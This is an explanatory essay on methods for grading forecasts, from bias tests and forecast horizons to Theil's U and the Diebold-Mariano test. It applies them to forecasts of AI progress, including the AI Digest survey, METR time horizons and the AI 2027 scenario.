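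Correcting a forecaster's bias by subtracting the average past error can make a forecast worse. The errors in CBO's 36 five-year forecasts of the three-month interest rate largely reflect one long decline in rates. Rates rose sharply in 2022, so a forecaster who had lowered an early-2021 forecast to allow for the bias would have made the error bigger.

*An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts* (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found little bias in the IMF's growth forecasts for the current and next year between 2004 and 2017, but forecasts for two to five years ahead were too high on average. Earlier evaluations had found that the IMF tended to overpredict growth and underpredict inflation.

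Some of this optimism may come from the skew in outcomes. Many countries grow steadily for years and then suffer a war, a disaster or a financial crisis, and few enjoy windfalls of the same size. If an economy grows by 4% in nine years out of ten and shrinks by 6% in the tenth, its average growth is 3%. A forecaster who always predicts 4% will be exactly right nine times in ten but have a mean error of +1 percentage point. That error is a fault only if the forecast was meant to be the average outcome rather than the most likely one.

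Celasun and colleagues dropped years with major natural disasters or cross-border conflicts, as well as the crisis year 2009, reasoning that forecasters could not have predicted these events. They also report the main results with 2009 included, so readers can compare the two. This answers most of the objection that a forecaster can never look bad if the grader removes every shock.

Most AI surveys ask for medians. If AI progress tends to come in upward jumps, so that large upside surprises are more common than large downside ones, an honest median will be below the average outcome. A fairer test of a median than its average error is to count how often the outcome lands above it, which should happen about half the time.

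### Leaning on purpose

Cochrane doubts that professional forecasters refused to learn for 20 years while their employers kept hiring them. One alternative is that forecasters deliberately bias their forecasts because overestimates and underestimates do different amounts of harm. A finance ministry that overestimates tax revenue may have to cut spending halfway through the year, while one that underestimates it has money left over. The ministry's best forecast is therefore a little lower than the revenue it expects.

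Graham Elliott, Ivana Komunjer and Allan Timmermann worked out how to test this defence in papers from 2005 and 2008. In one version of their method, an underestimate costs *w* × *e*² and an overestimate costs (1 − *w*) × *e*², so the costs are equal when *w* is one half. The forecaster who keeps the expected cost as low as possible will choose forecasts for which

*w* × (total size of underestimates) = (1 − *w*) × (total size of overestimates).

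*w* is therefore the overestimates' share of the total absolute error. If overestimates make up 80% of that total, the record is what a rational forecaster would produce if they considered an underestimate four times as bad as an overestimate of the same size.

Some value of *w* fits the mean error of any record, so the mean error alone can't refute the defence. The defence holds only if one *w* fits the errors however the grader sorts them by what the forecaster knew at the time. If forecasts made during recessions imply that *w* is 0.8 and those made during booms imply 0.3, the forecaster isn't consistent about which errors are worse. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann weight the errors by quantities the forecaster already knew, such as the previous error, and estimate the *w* that comes closest to satisfying all the resulting equations. They reject the defence if the remaining gap is larger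 than chance would explain.

In 2005 they applied the method to IMF and OECD forecasts of the G7 countries' budget deficits, and found that the result of a rationality test could change significantly if the test allowed forecasters to consider overprediction worse than underprediction, or the reverse. Their 2008 paper found that tests may have rejected the rationality of survey forecasts of nominal output growth largely because they assumed forecasters considered both kinds of error equally bad.

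The defence explains the interest-rate errors poorly. CBO says it aims to forecast the middle of the range of possible outcomes, so any bias is a mistake by its own standard. The Administration and the Blue Chip panel serve different audiences, yet their forecasts tended to be too high at the same times as CBO's.

### Testing the AI Digest survey

The AI Digest survey of 421 people is useful for testing bias because all its questions resolved at the end of 2025. The respondents were enthusiasts, recruited mainly through X and a newsletter. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Epoch AI reports the median forecasts for four benchmarks with percentage scores, including SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real software problems,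 and Cybench, which consists of tasks from cybersecurity competitions.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Outcome | Error (points) | Error (logit scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 | +0.55 |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | −20.0 | −1.03 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 | −0.57 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 | −0.03 |
| Mean | | | −6.6 | −0.27 |

The mean absolute error is 10.1 points and the RMSE is 12.3. The mean error of −6.6 points suggests that the forecasters were too cautious, but it is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The errors have a standard deviation of about 12.1, so the standard error of the mean is 12.1/√4, or about 6.0, and *t* is about −1.1. With four errors, *t* would have to be beyond −3.18. The 95% confidence interval for the bias runs from about −26 to +13 points, so these four results are consistent with forecasters who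 underestimate benchmarks by 20 points on average and with forecasters who overestimate them by 10.

The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression is even less useful here. The slope is 0.80 and the intercept about 19, but the 95% interval for the slope runs from about −1 to 2.6. This includes 0, and a slope of 0 would mean that the forecasts carried no information about which scores would be high.

On a percentage-point scale, a rise from 50% to 60% is the same size as a rise from 88% to 98%, although the last few problems on a test are usually the hardest. The logit scale gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. The overestimate on SWE-Bench Verified is about a third the size of the Cybench error in points but more than half its size in logits. In logits, the mean error is −0.27, and *t* falls to about −0.8.

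If the revenue forecast ($16 billion, against an outcome of $30.4 billion) is added, the grader has to choose a scale. An error of −$14.4 billion can't sensibly be averaged with errors in percentage points, because the result would depend on whether the grader wrote revenue in billions or millions. The grader could use the percentage error, −47%, which makes the mean of the five errors −14.7 and *t* about −1.6. Or the grader could use the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to outcome, −0.64, alongside the logit errors, which gives a mean of −0.34 and a *t* of about −1.3. With five errors, *t* would have to be below −2.78 to reject zero bias in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

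Epoch AI also reports a forecast that was too high rather than too low. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of the year, and the outcome was about 0.6%. The error is only +1.4 percentage points, but on the logit scale it is +1.18, the largest of the six. Including it shrinks the mean logit error to −0.09. The estimated bias is therefore either substantial or close to zero, depending on the scale and which questions are included, and none of the estimates passes the test. The IMF's evaluation office handles different scales by dividing each series' errors by their standard deviation, but a benchmark with one year of forecasts doesn't have enough history to do this.

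Counting how many outcomes were above the forecast avoids the problem of scale. The seven numerical questions are the six already discussed and RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, on which the forecast was 1.1 and the outcome 1.13. The outcome was above the median forecast on five of the seven. If each outcome had an independent 50% chance of being above the median forecast, five or more would be above it 23% of the time.

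The forecasters' written explanations are more informative than the tests for bias. Epoch AI concludes that many forecasters didn't extrapolate the existing trend on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, and that others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on it. Many who explained their revenue forecasts assumed two- to threefold growth a year, but revenue grew nearly fivefold. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, but they were no more accurate overall.

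An earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy examined a forecasting tournament with cash prizes on the website Metaculus. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power, in the number of AI papers and, to a lesser extent, in economic measures.

The defence that forecasters mind some errors more than others doesn't help the AI Digest forecasters much. On the four benchmarks, overestimates make up 7.1 of the 40.4 points of total absolute error, so *w* is 0.18. The errors would be rational for people who minded an overestimate almost five times as much as an underestimate. But most of these forecasters worried about AI catastrophe, so they would probably mind underestimating progress more.

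### Grading before the deadline

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, compared a wide range of forecasts with 18 months of progress. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and that AI experts had done somewhat better. The main exceptions were the leaders of AI companies, who had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were also mostly too slow. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so Todd often forecast halfway between that trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued.

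Many of the forecasts in Todd's review had not yet come due, which can make even perfectly calibrated forecasters look too cautious. Imagine 1,000 separate events, each with a 50% chance of happening within two years and the same chance of happening each month until it does. After one year, about 293 will have happened and can be graded "yes", but none can be graded "no" until the second year ends. A grader who scores only the settled questions after one year will find that forecasters said 50% and the events happened every time. After two years, about 500 will be graded "yes" and 500 "no".

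Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, demonstrated this early-resolution effect with a simulated forecaster who knew the exact probability of each of 100,000 random events. Lehmann graded the forecasts at ten dates, and they looked too low at every date except the last. The effect also appeared in real data from 2,018 settled yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. Only 35 of them had deadlines after Lehmann collected the data, but including those 35 raised the frequency of events, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points.

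Lehmann's remedy is to score only questions whose deadline has passed, even if the answer already seems clear. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) follows this rule, which excludes 35 events, and warns that sorting questions by how long they took to settle brings the same problem back. Lehmann would rather ask forecasters for a probability for each year, so that a grader can score the years that have already passed.

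Grading early is especially likely to bias results against forecasts that AI won't do something, because they can fail at any time but can't be confirmed until the deadline. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) graded ten predictions for the year on August 13. One predicted that AI wouldn't be able to play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult video game, as well as a typical ten-year-old. That prediction had already failed, since Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May and Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours in June. If the models had kept getting stuck, the grader would have had to wait until the end of December to mark it correct.

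These are the main comparisons in Todd's review, with the METR figure from the Forecasting Research Institute:

| Forecast | Due | Latest figure | What remains of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: 32% (Todd) | End of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | At least −62 points |
| LiveCodeBench Pro: 23% (Todd) | End of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | At least −30 points |
| 80% METR time horizon: 3 hours (public median) | End of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 | At least −0.1 hours |
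| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic: $90 billion (superforecasters) | End of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Probable underestimate |
| Revenue of the largest AI company: $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | September 2026 | About $65 billion | −$27 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI: 4% (most panelists) | End of 2025 | 5.7% | −1.7 points |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem: about 2054 (AI researchers) | No fixed date | Apparent solution in September 2026 | Can't be tested on its own |

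Two of these forecasts had already come due, so the objection doesn't apply to them. The FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro misses will also remain misses, because each question asks for the best score so far, which can only rise. Todd was more optimistic than most panelists on both questions, so most panelists' errors will be larger than his.

The LiveCodeBench Pro result rests on few problems, though. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's account noted that the hard section had 15 problems at the time. The median expert's forecast for 2026, 14%, amounts to about two of them, and the 53% result is eight. The forecast still missed clearly, but a model's luck on one or two problems would move the score by about 7 to 13 points.

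Only the public's METR forecast has clearly missed, since the figure recorded in May was still below the expert and superforecaster medians. The revenue miss is likely to last, but annualised revenue can fall or a company can restate it, so the grader should wait for the year-end figure.

The maths question is the most striking entry, and the early-resolution effect weakens it most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, less than two years later, and that formal validation could take several years. Even if the solution stands, the miss may not show bias, because surveys like this ask about many milestones. If perfectly calibrated researchers gave a median date 30 years away for each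 of 30 independent milestones, there would still be a 75% chance of at least one happening within two years.

To test for bias, a grader would need the probability that the researchers gave to the first two years, for this milestone and every other. FrontierMath scores also rose far faster than the LEAP panel had separately forecast, and this is better evidence that people underestimated AI's progress in maths. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027.

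The effect also makes groups of forecasters harder to compare. AI company leaders often make bold predictions for the next few months, so a grader can soon record the failures. Superforecasters mostly gave cautious figures for the end of 2026 or 2030, and an interim grader can mark wrong only the figures that actual results have already exceeded. Part of the difference between the two groups in Todd's review could therefore come from their different deadlines. A fair comparison would use questions with the same deadline, graded after it passes.

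The forecasts that have come due don't all err in the same direction. *AI 2027* was too low on revenue, but Todd puts overall progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which means it overestimated progress overall. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion instead of the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation was behind. Todd also notes that most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

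*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the influential forecasts were far too high. Naam compares them with the length of the tasks that models complete in practice inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, METR time horizons extrapolated from other benchmark results are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario's forecasts are 111 and 114 times as long.

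Those are huge errors if the forecasts were about everyday research work. It is fair to read *AI 2027* that way, because its story depends on AI doing real research, but not a LEAP panelist's forecast of the METR time horizon, which resolves on METR's own tasks. The underestimates in the table are therefore still underestimates. But Naam's figures do show that a forecaster could underestimate AI's performance on the benchmark and still greatly overestimate what it can do in ordinary work, by assuming that the benchmark performance carries over.

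## Judging errors by forecast horizon

A grader can't tell whether an error is large without knowing how far ahead the forecaster was looking. Missing a year's growth by one percentage point would be a poor result for a forecast made that December, when data for three quarters are already out, but ordinary for one made two years earlier. If a grader pools early and late forecasts, the average error depends mostly on how many of each there are.

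Economists compare errors at the same forecast horizon. Errors in forecasts of growth rates rise with the horizon and then level off, but errors in forecasts of an AI measure that keeps doubling continue to rise.

### Why errors in growth rates level off

Growth fluctuates around a long-run average. In a simple model, next quarter's growth *y* keeps a fraction *φ* of this quarter's departure from the average *μ* and adds a new surprise *u* with standard deviation *σ*:

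*y*ₜ₊₁ − *μ* = *φ*(*y*ₜ − *μ*) + *u*ₜ₊₁

The best forecast *h* quarters ahead is *μ* + *φ*^*h* (*y*ₜ − *μ*), and its expected squared error (MSE) is

MSE(*h*) = *σ*²(1 + *φ*² + *φ*⁴ + … + *φ*^(2*h*−2)) = *σ*²(1 − *φ*^(2*h*)) / (1 − *φ*²).

Each extra quarter adds one more surprise, but the effects of old surprises fade, so the expected squared error grows by less each quarter. It approaches *σ*²/(1 − *φ*²), the ordinary variance of growth, which is also the expected squared error of a forecaster who ignores current conditions and always predicts the long-run average.

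John Galbraith built a measure on this comparison in *Content Horizons for Forecasts of Economic Time Series*. Forecast content is the share of the long-run average's squared error that a forecast removes:

*C*(*h*) = 1 − MSE of the forecast / MSE of the long-run average.

In the simple model *C*(*h*) is *φ*^(2*h*), so it depends only on how long departures from the average last.

| Quarters ahead | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
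|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content if *φ* = 0.5 | 25% | 6% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Content if *φ* = 0.9 | 81% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 8% |

The *content horizon* is the point beyond which content is zero or less. In the simple model, content never quite reaches zero, but forecasters have to estimate *φ* and *μ* from limited data, and errors in those estimates can make a distant forecast worse than just predicting the average.

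### How far ahead economic forecasts carry information

In *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, Galbraith and Tkacz (2007) estimated content horizons for 19 American and Canadian series, using data from 1969 to 2004. They tried several statistical methods on each series and looked for the longest content horizon that any method achieved. Growth in GDP and in industrial production was hard to forecast beyond the shortest horizon. Inflation forecasts still had measurable content at 36 months, the longest horizon they considered for monthly data.

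They warn that the result may overstate how predictable inflation is. If average inflation shifted during the period, as it may well have done between the 1970s and the 1990s, a long spell above or below the overall average looks like a persistent and therefore predictable departure. The choice of measure also matters. Twelve-month inflation is easier to forecast than one-month inflation, because successive twelve-month figures share eleven months of data.

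Galbraith and Tkacz then checked about eighty published forecasting studies. For GDP and industrial production, the typical study forecast further ahead than the content horizon they had estimated. By contrast, they note, meteorologists usually issue daily temperature forecasts to the public only about seven days ahead.

Those results come from statistical models. *How far ahead can we forecast?* (Isiklar and Lahiri, 2006) studies professional forecasters, using Consensus Economics surveys of 18 rich countries from 1989 to 2004. The panels forecast each calendar year's growth 24 times, once a month from January of the year before. For most countries the forecasts barely improved over the first six months, and Isiklar and Lahiri concluded that forecasts more than 18 months ahead have little value. At 24 months, the consensus beat a forecast of no change in growth for at most seven countries.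 At 12 months, it did so for all but Ireland and Portugal.

The no-change rule had an unfair advantage at longer horizons because it used the previous year's growth, which nobody knew yet when the forecasts were made. The panels were mostly more accurate, at every horizon, than rules that used only older data, such as average growth over ten years. So the 18-month limit is better read as the horizon at which new information starts to arrive than as the point where forecasts become worthless.

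The forecasts improved fastest about a year before the end of the target year, because news that arrives around the start of the year can affect all four quarters in the annual average. A surprise in the last quarter can affect only one of them, and the effects of a surprise long before the year begins have mostly faded by the time it starts.

### A test that needs several horizons

Andrew Patton and Allan Timmermann turned this pattern into a test in 2012. If a forecaster uses information well, the average squared error should not shrink as the horizon lengthens. A forecaster whose two-year forecasts are more accurate than their one-year forecasts could improve the one-year forecasts by reusing the two-year forecasts made a year earlier.

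To run the test, the grader:

1. collects forecasts of the same outcomes at several horizons;
2. subtracts the squared error at each horizon from the squared error at the next longer one;
3. averages these differences over all the outcomes;
4. asks whether any negative averages are, taken together, larger than chance would explain.

Failure suggests that forecasters misread news or add noise when they revise. Patton and Timmermann illustrated their tests on the Federal Reserve's Greenbook forecasts.

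A related check compares how much forecasts vary at different horizons, which doesn't require outcomes. The variance of outcomes equals the variance of good forecasts plus the variance of their errors. Errors grow with the horizon, so forecasts made further ahead should vary less. Isiklar and Lahiri found this pattern in their survey data. Outcomes should also vary more than forecasts, and they did in most countries, although the last few forecasts for France, Germany, Denmark, Japan and the UK varied slightly more than the outcomes.

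One early study, Open Philanthropy (2023), tried to relate the accuracy of AI forecasts to their horizon. It analyzed the Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned in 2019, in which forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks. The tournament had 111 questions with horizons from six months to more than six years, and the study covered the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. It used a logarithmic score, on which zero means the forecast did no better than spreading probability evenly over the question's range. The average was 0.70, against 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus. The score did not change with the time between a question's closing and its resolution.

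The near-zero slope is weak evidence that AI forecasts stay accurate at longer horizons. Its 95% interval runs from −0.002 to +0.002. If the analysis measured time in days, that interval is consistent with the score falling by 0.7 for each extra year, which would erase the entire average score. The questions also differed from one horizon to the next, whereas Patton and Timmermann compare forecasts of the same outcome. Question writers tend to set a wider range for a more distant date, and a wider range makes it easier to beat a forecast that spreads probability evenly across it. Many of the longest questions were still open, so the comparison was mostly between horizons of under one year and about two years.

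### Levels that keep doubling

Economists mostly forecast growth rates. Many AI forecasts are of levels that compound, such as a METR time horizon or a company's revenue, and the error in these forecasts can grow without limit as the forecast horizon lengthens.

Take the base-2 logarithm of the level, so that one unit is one doubling. Suppose it rises by *g* doublings a month on average, plus a surprise *u* each month with standard deviation *σ*, and suppose the level never falls back after a surprise. A forecaster who estimates the growth rate as *ĝ* will, after *h* months, have the error

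*e*(*h*) = *h*(*ĝ* − *g*) − (*u*₁ + … + *u*ₕ).

If *τ* is the typical size of the mistake in the growth rate, the RMSE is

RMSE(*h*) = √(*σ*²*h* + *τ*²*h*²).

The first term comes from noise and grows with the square root of the horizon. The second comes from the wrong growth rate, which costs *h* times the monthly mistake. The two are equal when *h* = *σ*²/*τ*², and beyond that point the growth rate matters more. With illustrative values of *σ* = 0.2 and *τ* = 0.05 doublings, they are equal at 16 months:

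| Months ahead | Error from noise (doublings) | Error from growth rate (doublings) | Total (doublings) | Typical miss, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 64 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 12 |

Errors in forecasts of the level of GDP also compound with the horizon, but more slowly. A forecaster who is wrong about growth by half a percentage point a year will miss the level of GDP by about 5% after ten years. If a forecaster expects an AI measure to double every seven months and it doubles every four, the forecast will be too low by a factor of 4.4 after 20 months.

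Galbraith's content measure doesn't apply to such a level, because there is no long-run average to compare the forecast with. A grader could try applying it to the growth rate instead, but METR's record is short and estimates of the doubling time have kept falling. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, both on the old tasks and on a series that spliced the old and new results. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated a doubling time for each of the two latest years. The last column shows what each estimate implies for a model that starts at one hour.

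| Estimate | Doubling time | One hour becomes, after 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, long-run trend | 210 days | 7.5 hours |
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 8.6 hours |
| Greenblatt, 2024 only | 185 days | 10 hours |
| Greenblatt, 2025 up to August | 135 days | 23 hours |
| METR, since 2023, version 1.1 | 131 days | 25 hours |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 47 hours |

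These estimates share many of the same models and tasks, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence. Part of the fall comes from METR's change of tasks. Still, the forecasters who rely on the measure have lowered their own estimates. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues cut their median estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of spending on compute. In November, METR still estimated a doubling every 3.6 months, which is tenfold a year.

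### A 20-month forecast of the METR time horizon

In March 2025 the longest METR time horizon was about one hour, and METR's published trend was a doubling every seven months. A forecaster who extended that trend to November 2026, 20 months later, would have predicted 2^(20/7), or about 7 hours. METR then reported time horizons of up to 27 hours.

The error is −20 in hours and log₂(7.2/27), or about −1.9, in doublings. The level doubled 4.8 times in 20 months, or once every 4.2 months. The forecaster's growth rate was too low by about 0.095 doublings a month, which adds up to 1.9 doublings over the 20 months.

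The same miss can be expressed in time. A *timing error* is the date the forecast path reaches a level minus the date that level was actually reached. The seven-month trend reaches 27 hours in December 2027, after 33 months, so its timing error is +13 months. The error is positive because the forecast date was too late, even though the forecast level was too low.

The 27-hour figure comes from newer and harder tasks than the one-hour figure, so the change of tasks may account for some of the 1.9 doublings. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 for a systematic error in the human timings equals 1.2 doublings. If such an error inflated only the new figure, the miss would shrink to 0.7 doublings, or about five months. If it deflated only the new figure, the miss would grow to 3.1 doublings. An error that affected both figures equally would cancel out. The forecast was therefore probably too low, but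 the size of the miss is uncertain by more than half in either direction.

Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours, which Cotra had come to consider too low by March, had a shorter horizon and a faster trend behind it. METR's November figure of 27 hours is well inside Cotra's range and puts the error at only −0.2 doublings so far. The error can only get worse, since the question is about the year's best result. The change of tasks muddies this comparison too, but it shows that an early verdict on a level is worth little when the latest measurement is as uncertain as it was in March.

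### The pace of progress in *AI 2027*

A grader can combine otherwise unrelated forecasts by measuring their errors in time. The same benchmark error can look quite different on a percentage scale and a logit scale, but a forecast path reaches a given score on the same date on both. The grader needs a whole path, or at least enough points to draw one, and the method works only for quantities that mostly move in one direction. GDP growth passes 2% many times, so asking when it reaches 2% makes little sense.

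Very large errors in level can also be easier to understand when converted into time. Naam puts the task lengths in *AI 2027* at 111 times those inside OpenAI, a gap of 6.8 doublings. If OpenAI's figure doubled every 3.6 months, it would take about two years to reach the level the scenario gave for today, and longer at the slower growth Naam reports for June to October 2026.

A forecast that is steadily too fast or too slow has a timing error that grows with the horizon, so graders of *AI 2027* use a ratio instead. The *pace of progress* is

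*p* = time the forecast path takes to reach the observed level / time reality took.

A pace of 1 means reality is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast as forecast. The seven-month trend above gives a pace of 33/20, or about 1.7. In *AI 2027*, the leading AI company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, for a pace of about 0.33. The scenario also had the top score on SWE-Bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. That is 2.5 of the 13 points, or a pace of about 0.2 if the forecast path is a straight line.

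Lifland and Kokotajlo reached their February 2026 grade of about 65% by collecting such multipliers for the scenario's 2025 predictions. Each multiplier can depend heavily on which forecast the grader uses, as the METR time horizon shows. At 80% success, progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on their published graph, which contained an error. Readers saw the published curve, so a strict grader would use 0.66.

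The overall figure also depends on the weighting. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories and then across them, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the kind of average. Averaging the predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. If four of six predictions are in one category and run at a pace of 1.0, and the other two are alone in their categories at 0.2 and 0.8, the average over predictions is 0.83 and the average over categories is 0.67. Lifland and Kokotajlo consider the category average the better indicator. It prevents several measures of much the same thing from counting several times, but it also gives a category with one poorly measured entry as much influence as any other.

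The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the real world. By the group's own estimate, AI's *uplift* to software research (how much it speeds up the people doing the work) was at only 17% of the predicted pace, while revenue was at 80%. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. The uplift figure is hard to interpret, since Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute the shortfall mainly to having lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025, which means the scenario's starting level was too high.

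In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the grade from 65% to between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures and how they were averaged. They also dropped the late-2025 compute predictions and the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the very slow SWE-Bench Verified result, and split uplift into public and internal figures. Retiring old predictions is reasonable, but the rise reflects both faster progress and a different list of predictions. To tell whether progress sped up, a grader should calculate both grades using only the predictions that appear in both lists.

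Events are harder to put on this scale. The August review found that the scenario's early-2026 section, on coding automation, was close to what happened. It counted the mid-2026 section as a miss because China had not consolidated its AI projects as the scenario described.

If the pace *p* stays constant, dividing the time from publication to any date in the scenario by *p* gives the new time from publication. *AI 2027* starts in April 2025 and places the move from full coding automation to superintelligence within 2027, 21 to 33 months later.

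| Pace | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

The gap between the rows widens for more distant milestones, as does the error from a wrong growth rate. The choice of averaging can easily change the grade by ten points, which moves the first milestone by four months and the second by about six.

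Nobody involved expects the pace to stay constant. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, and adding this to their model moved the period at 65% to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. AI that speeds up AI research would move it earlier.

A pace below 100% also doesn't prove that the group's forecasts were too early. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) uses 2027 because it was the group's most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. When the possible dates stretch far into the future, the most likely year comes before the median, so the event will usually happen after the most likely year. The scenario is best graded as a path, and the medians separately.

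In November a new estimate put the measure that had lagged most ahead of the scenario. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Gaining five months in about 19 means a pace roughly 1.3 times the scenario's. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had a probability of under 4% in the most aggressive version of their own model. If the estimate is right, that is a large miss for such a short horizon. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

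## Comparing forecasters with simple rules and with the consensus

A grader can't learn much about skill from an average error without knowing how hard the forecasts were. Economists judge difficulty by checking how well a simple rule would have done, such as predicting that inflation next year will be the same as last year. They call this a *naive forecast*. They also compare forecasters with the consensus, which is the average forecast in a survey, because anyone who reads the survey can copy it.

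### Theil's U

The simplest comparison is a ratio that economists named after the Dutch econometrician Henri Theil:

*U* = RMSE of the forecaster / RMSE of the naive forecast.

If *U* is below 1, the forecaster beat the rule. Theil published two statistics called *U* in the 1960s, and the earlier one always falls between 0 and 1, so readers should check which formula produced a value such as 0.4.

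Suppose a forecaster and a no-change rule both predict inflation for eight years, with these errors in percentage points:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| No change | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.7 | −1.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.0 |

The squared errors add up to 2.90 for the forecaster and 5.40 for the rule, so *U* is √(2.90/5.40), or 0.73. The forecaster's typical error is about a quarter smaller than the rule's.

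### The Diebold-Mariano test

Eight years is a short record, and the forecaster may have been lucky. In 1995 Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a test of whether the difference in accuracy is larger than chance would explain. In the example it works like this:

1. For each year, subtract the rule's squared error from the forecaster's. The differences are −0.56, −0.16, 0.15, −0.85, −0.12, −0.44, 0.12 and −0.64. A negative number means the forecaster did better.
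2. Average them. The mean difference *d̄* is −0.31.
3. Estimate the variance of the differences, allowing for overlap. For forecasts *h* periods ahead, *V* = *γ*₀ + 2(*γ*₁ + … + *γ*ₕ₋₁), where *γ*₀ is the ordinary variance and *γ*ₖ is the covariance between differences *k* periods apart. For one-year forecasts *V* is just *γ*₀, here 0.117.
4. Divide the mean by its standard error: DM = *d̄* / √(*V*/*n*) = −2.59.
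5. Correct for the small sample.

David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold supplied the correction in 1997, because the original test finds differences too often in short records. They multiply the statistic by

√[(*n* + 1 − 2*h* + *h*(*h* − 1)/*n*) / *n*]

and compare the result with a *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom instead of a normal distribution. In the example the multiplier is 0.94 and the corrected statistic is −2.42, which just passes the 5% threshold of ±2.36. The multiplier is 0.99 for 40 forecasts one step ahead and 0.91 for 40 forecasts four steps ahead. For eight forecasts four steps ahead it is 0.56, so the original statistic would have to be enormous.

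Step 3 can also fail. If the same eight pairs of errors came from two-year forecasts, the grader would have to add twice the covariance between neighbouring years, which is −0.068. *V* would then be −0.018, and the grader couldn't take its square root. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) showed in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* that this happens frequently with multi-step forecasts at the sample sizes researchers use in practice. One remedy they examine is a variance formula that can't give a negative result.

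Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe the test as essentially a robust *t*-statistic, and suggest that its success would have been limited if it had applied only to judgmental forecasts, because there are so few. Researchers mostly use it to compare statistical models, which can produce a forecast for any past date. AI forecasts are nearly all judgmental, and a person can't make a forecast for 2019 after the fact.

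### Inflation and the no-change rule

Naive forecasts can be hard to beat. In 2001 Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian examined forecasts of American inflation over the previous 15 years. Many economists forecast inflation with a *Phillips curve*, a relationship in which low unemployment pushes inflation up. Atkeson and Ohanian compared a textbook version, two more elaborate versions and the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts with the rule that inflation over the next year would equal inflation over the past year. None was more accurate than the rule. The forecasts were also no better than a coin flip at predicting whether inflation would rise or fall.

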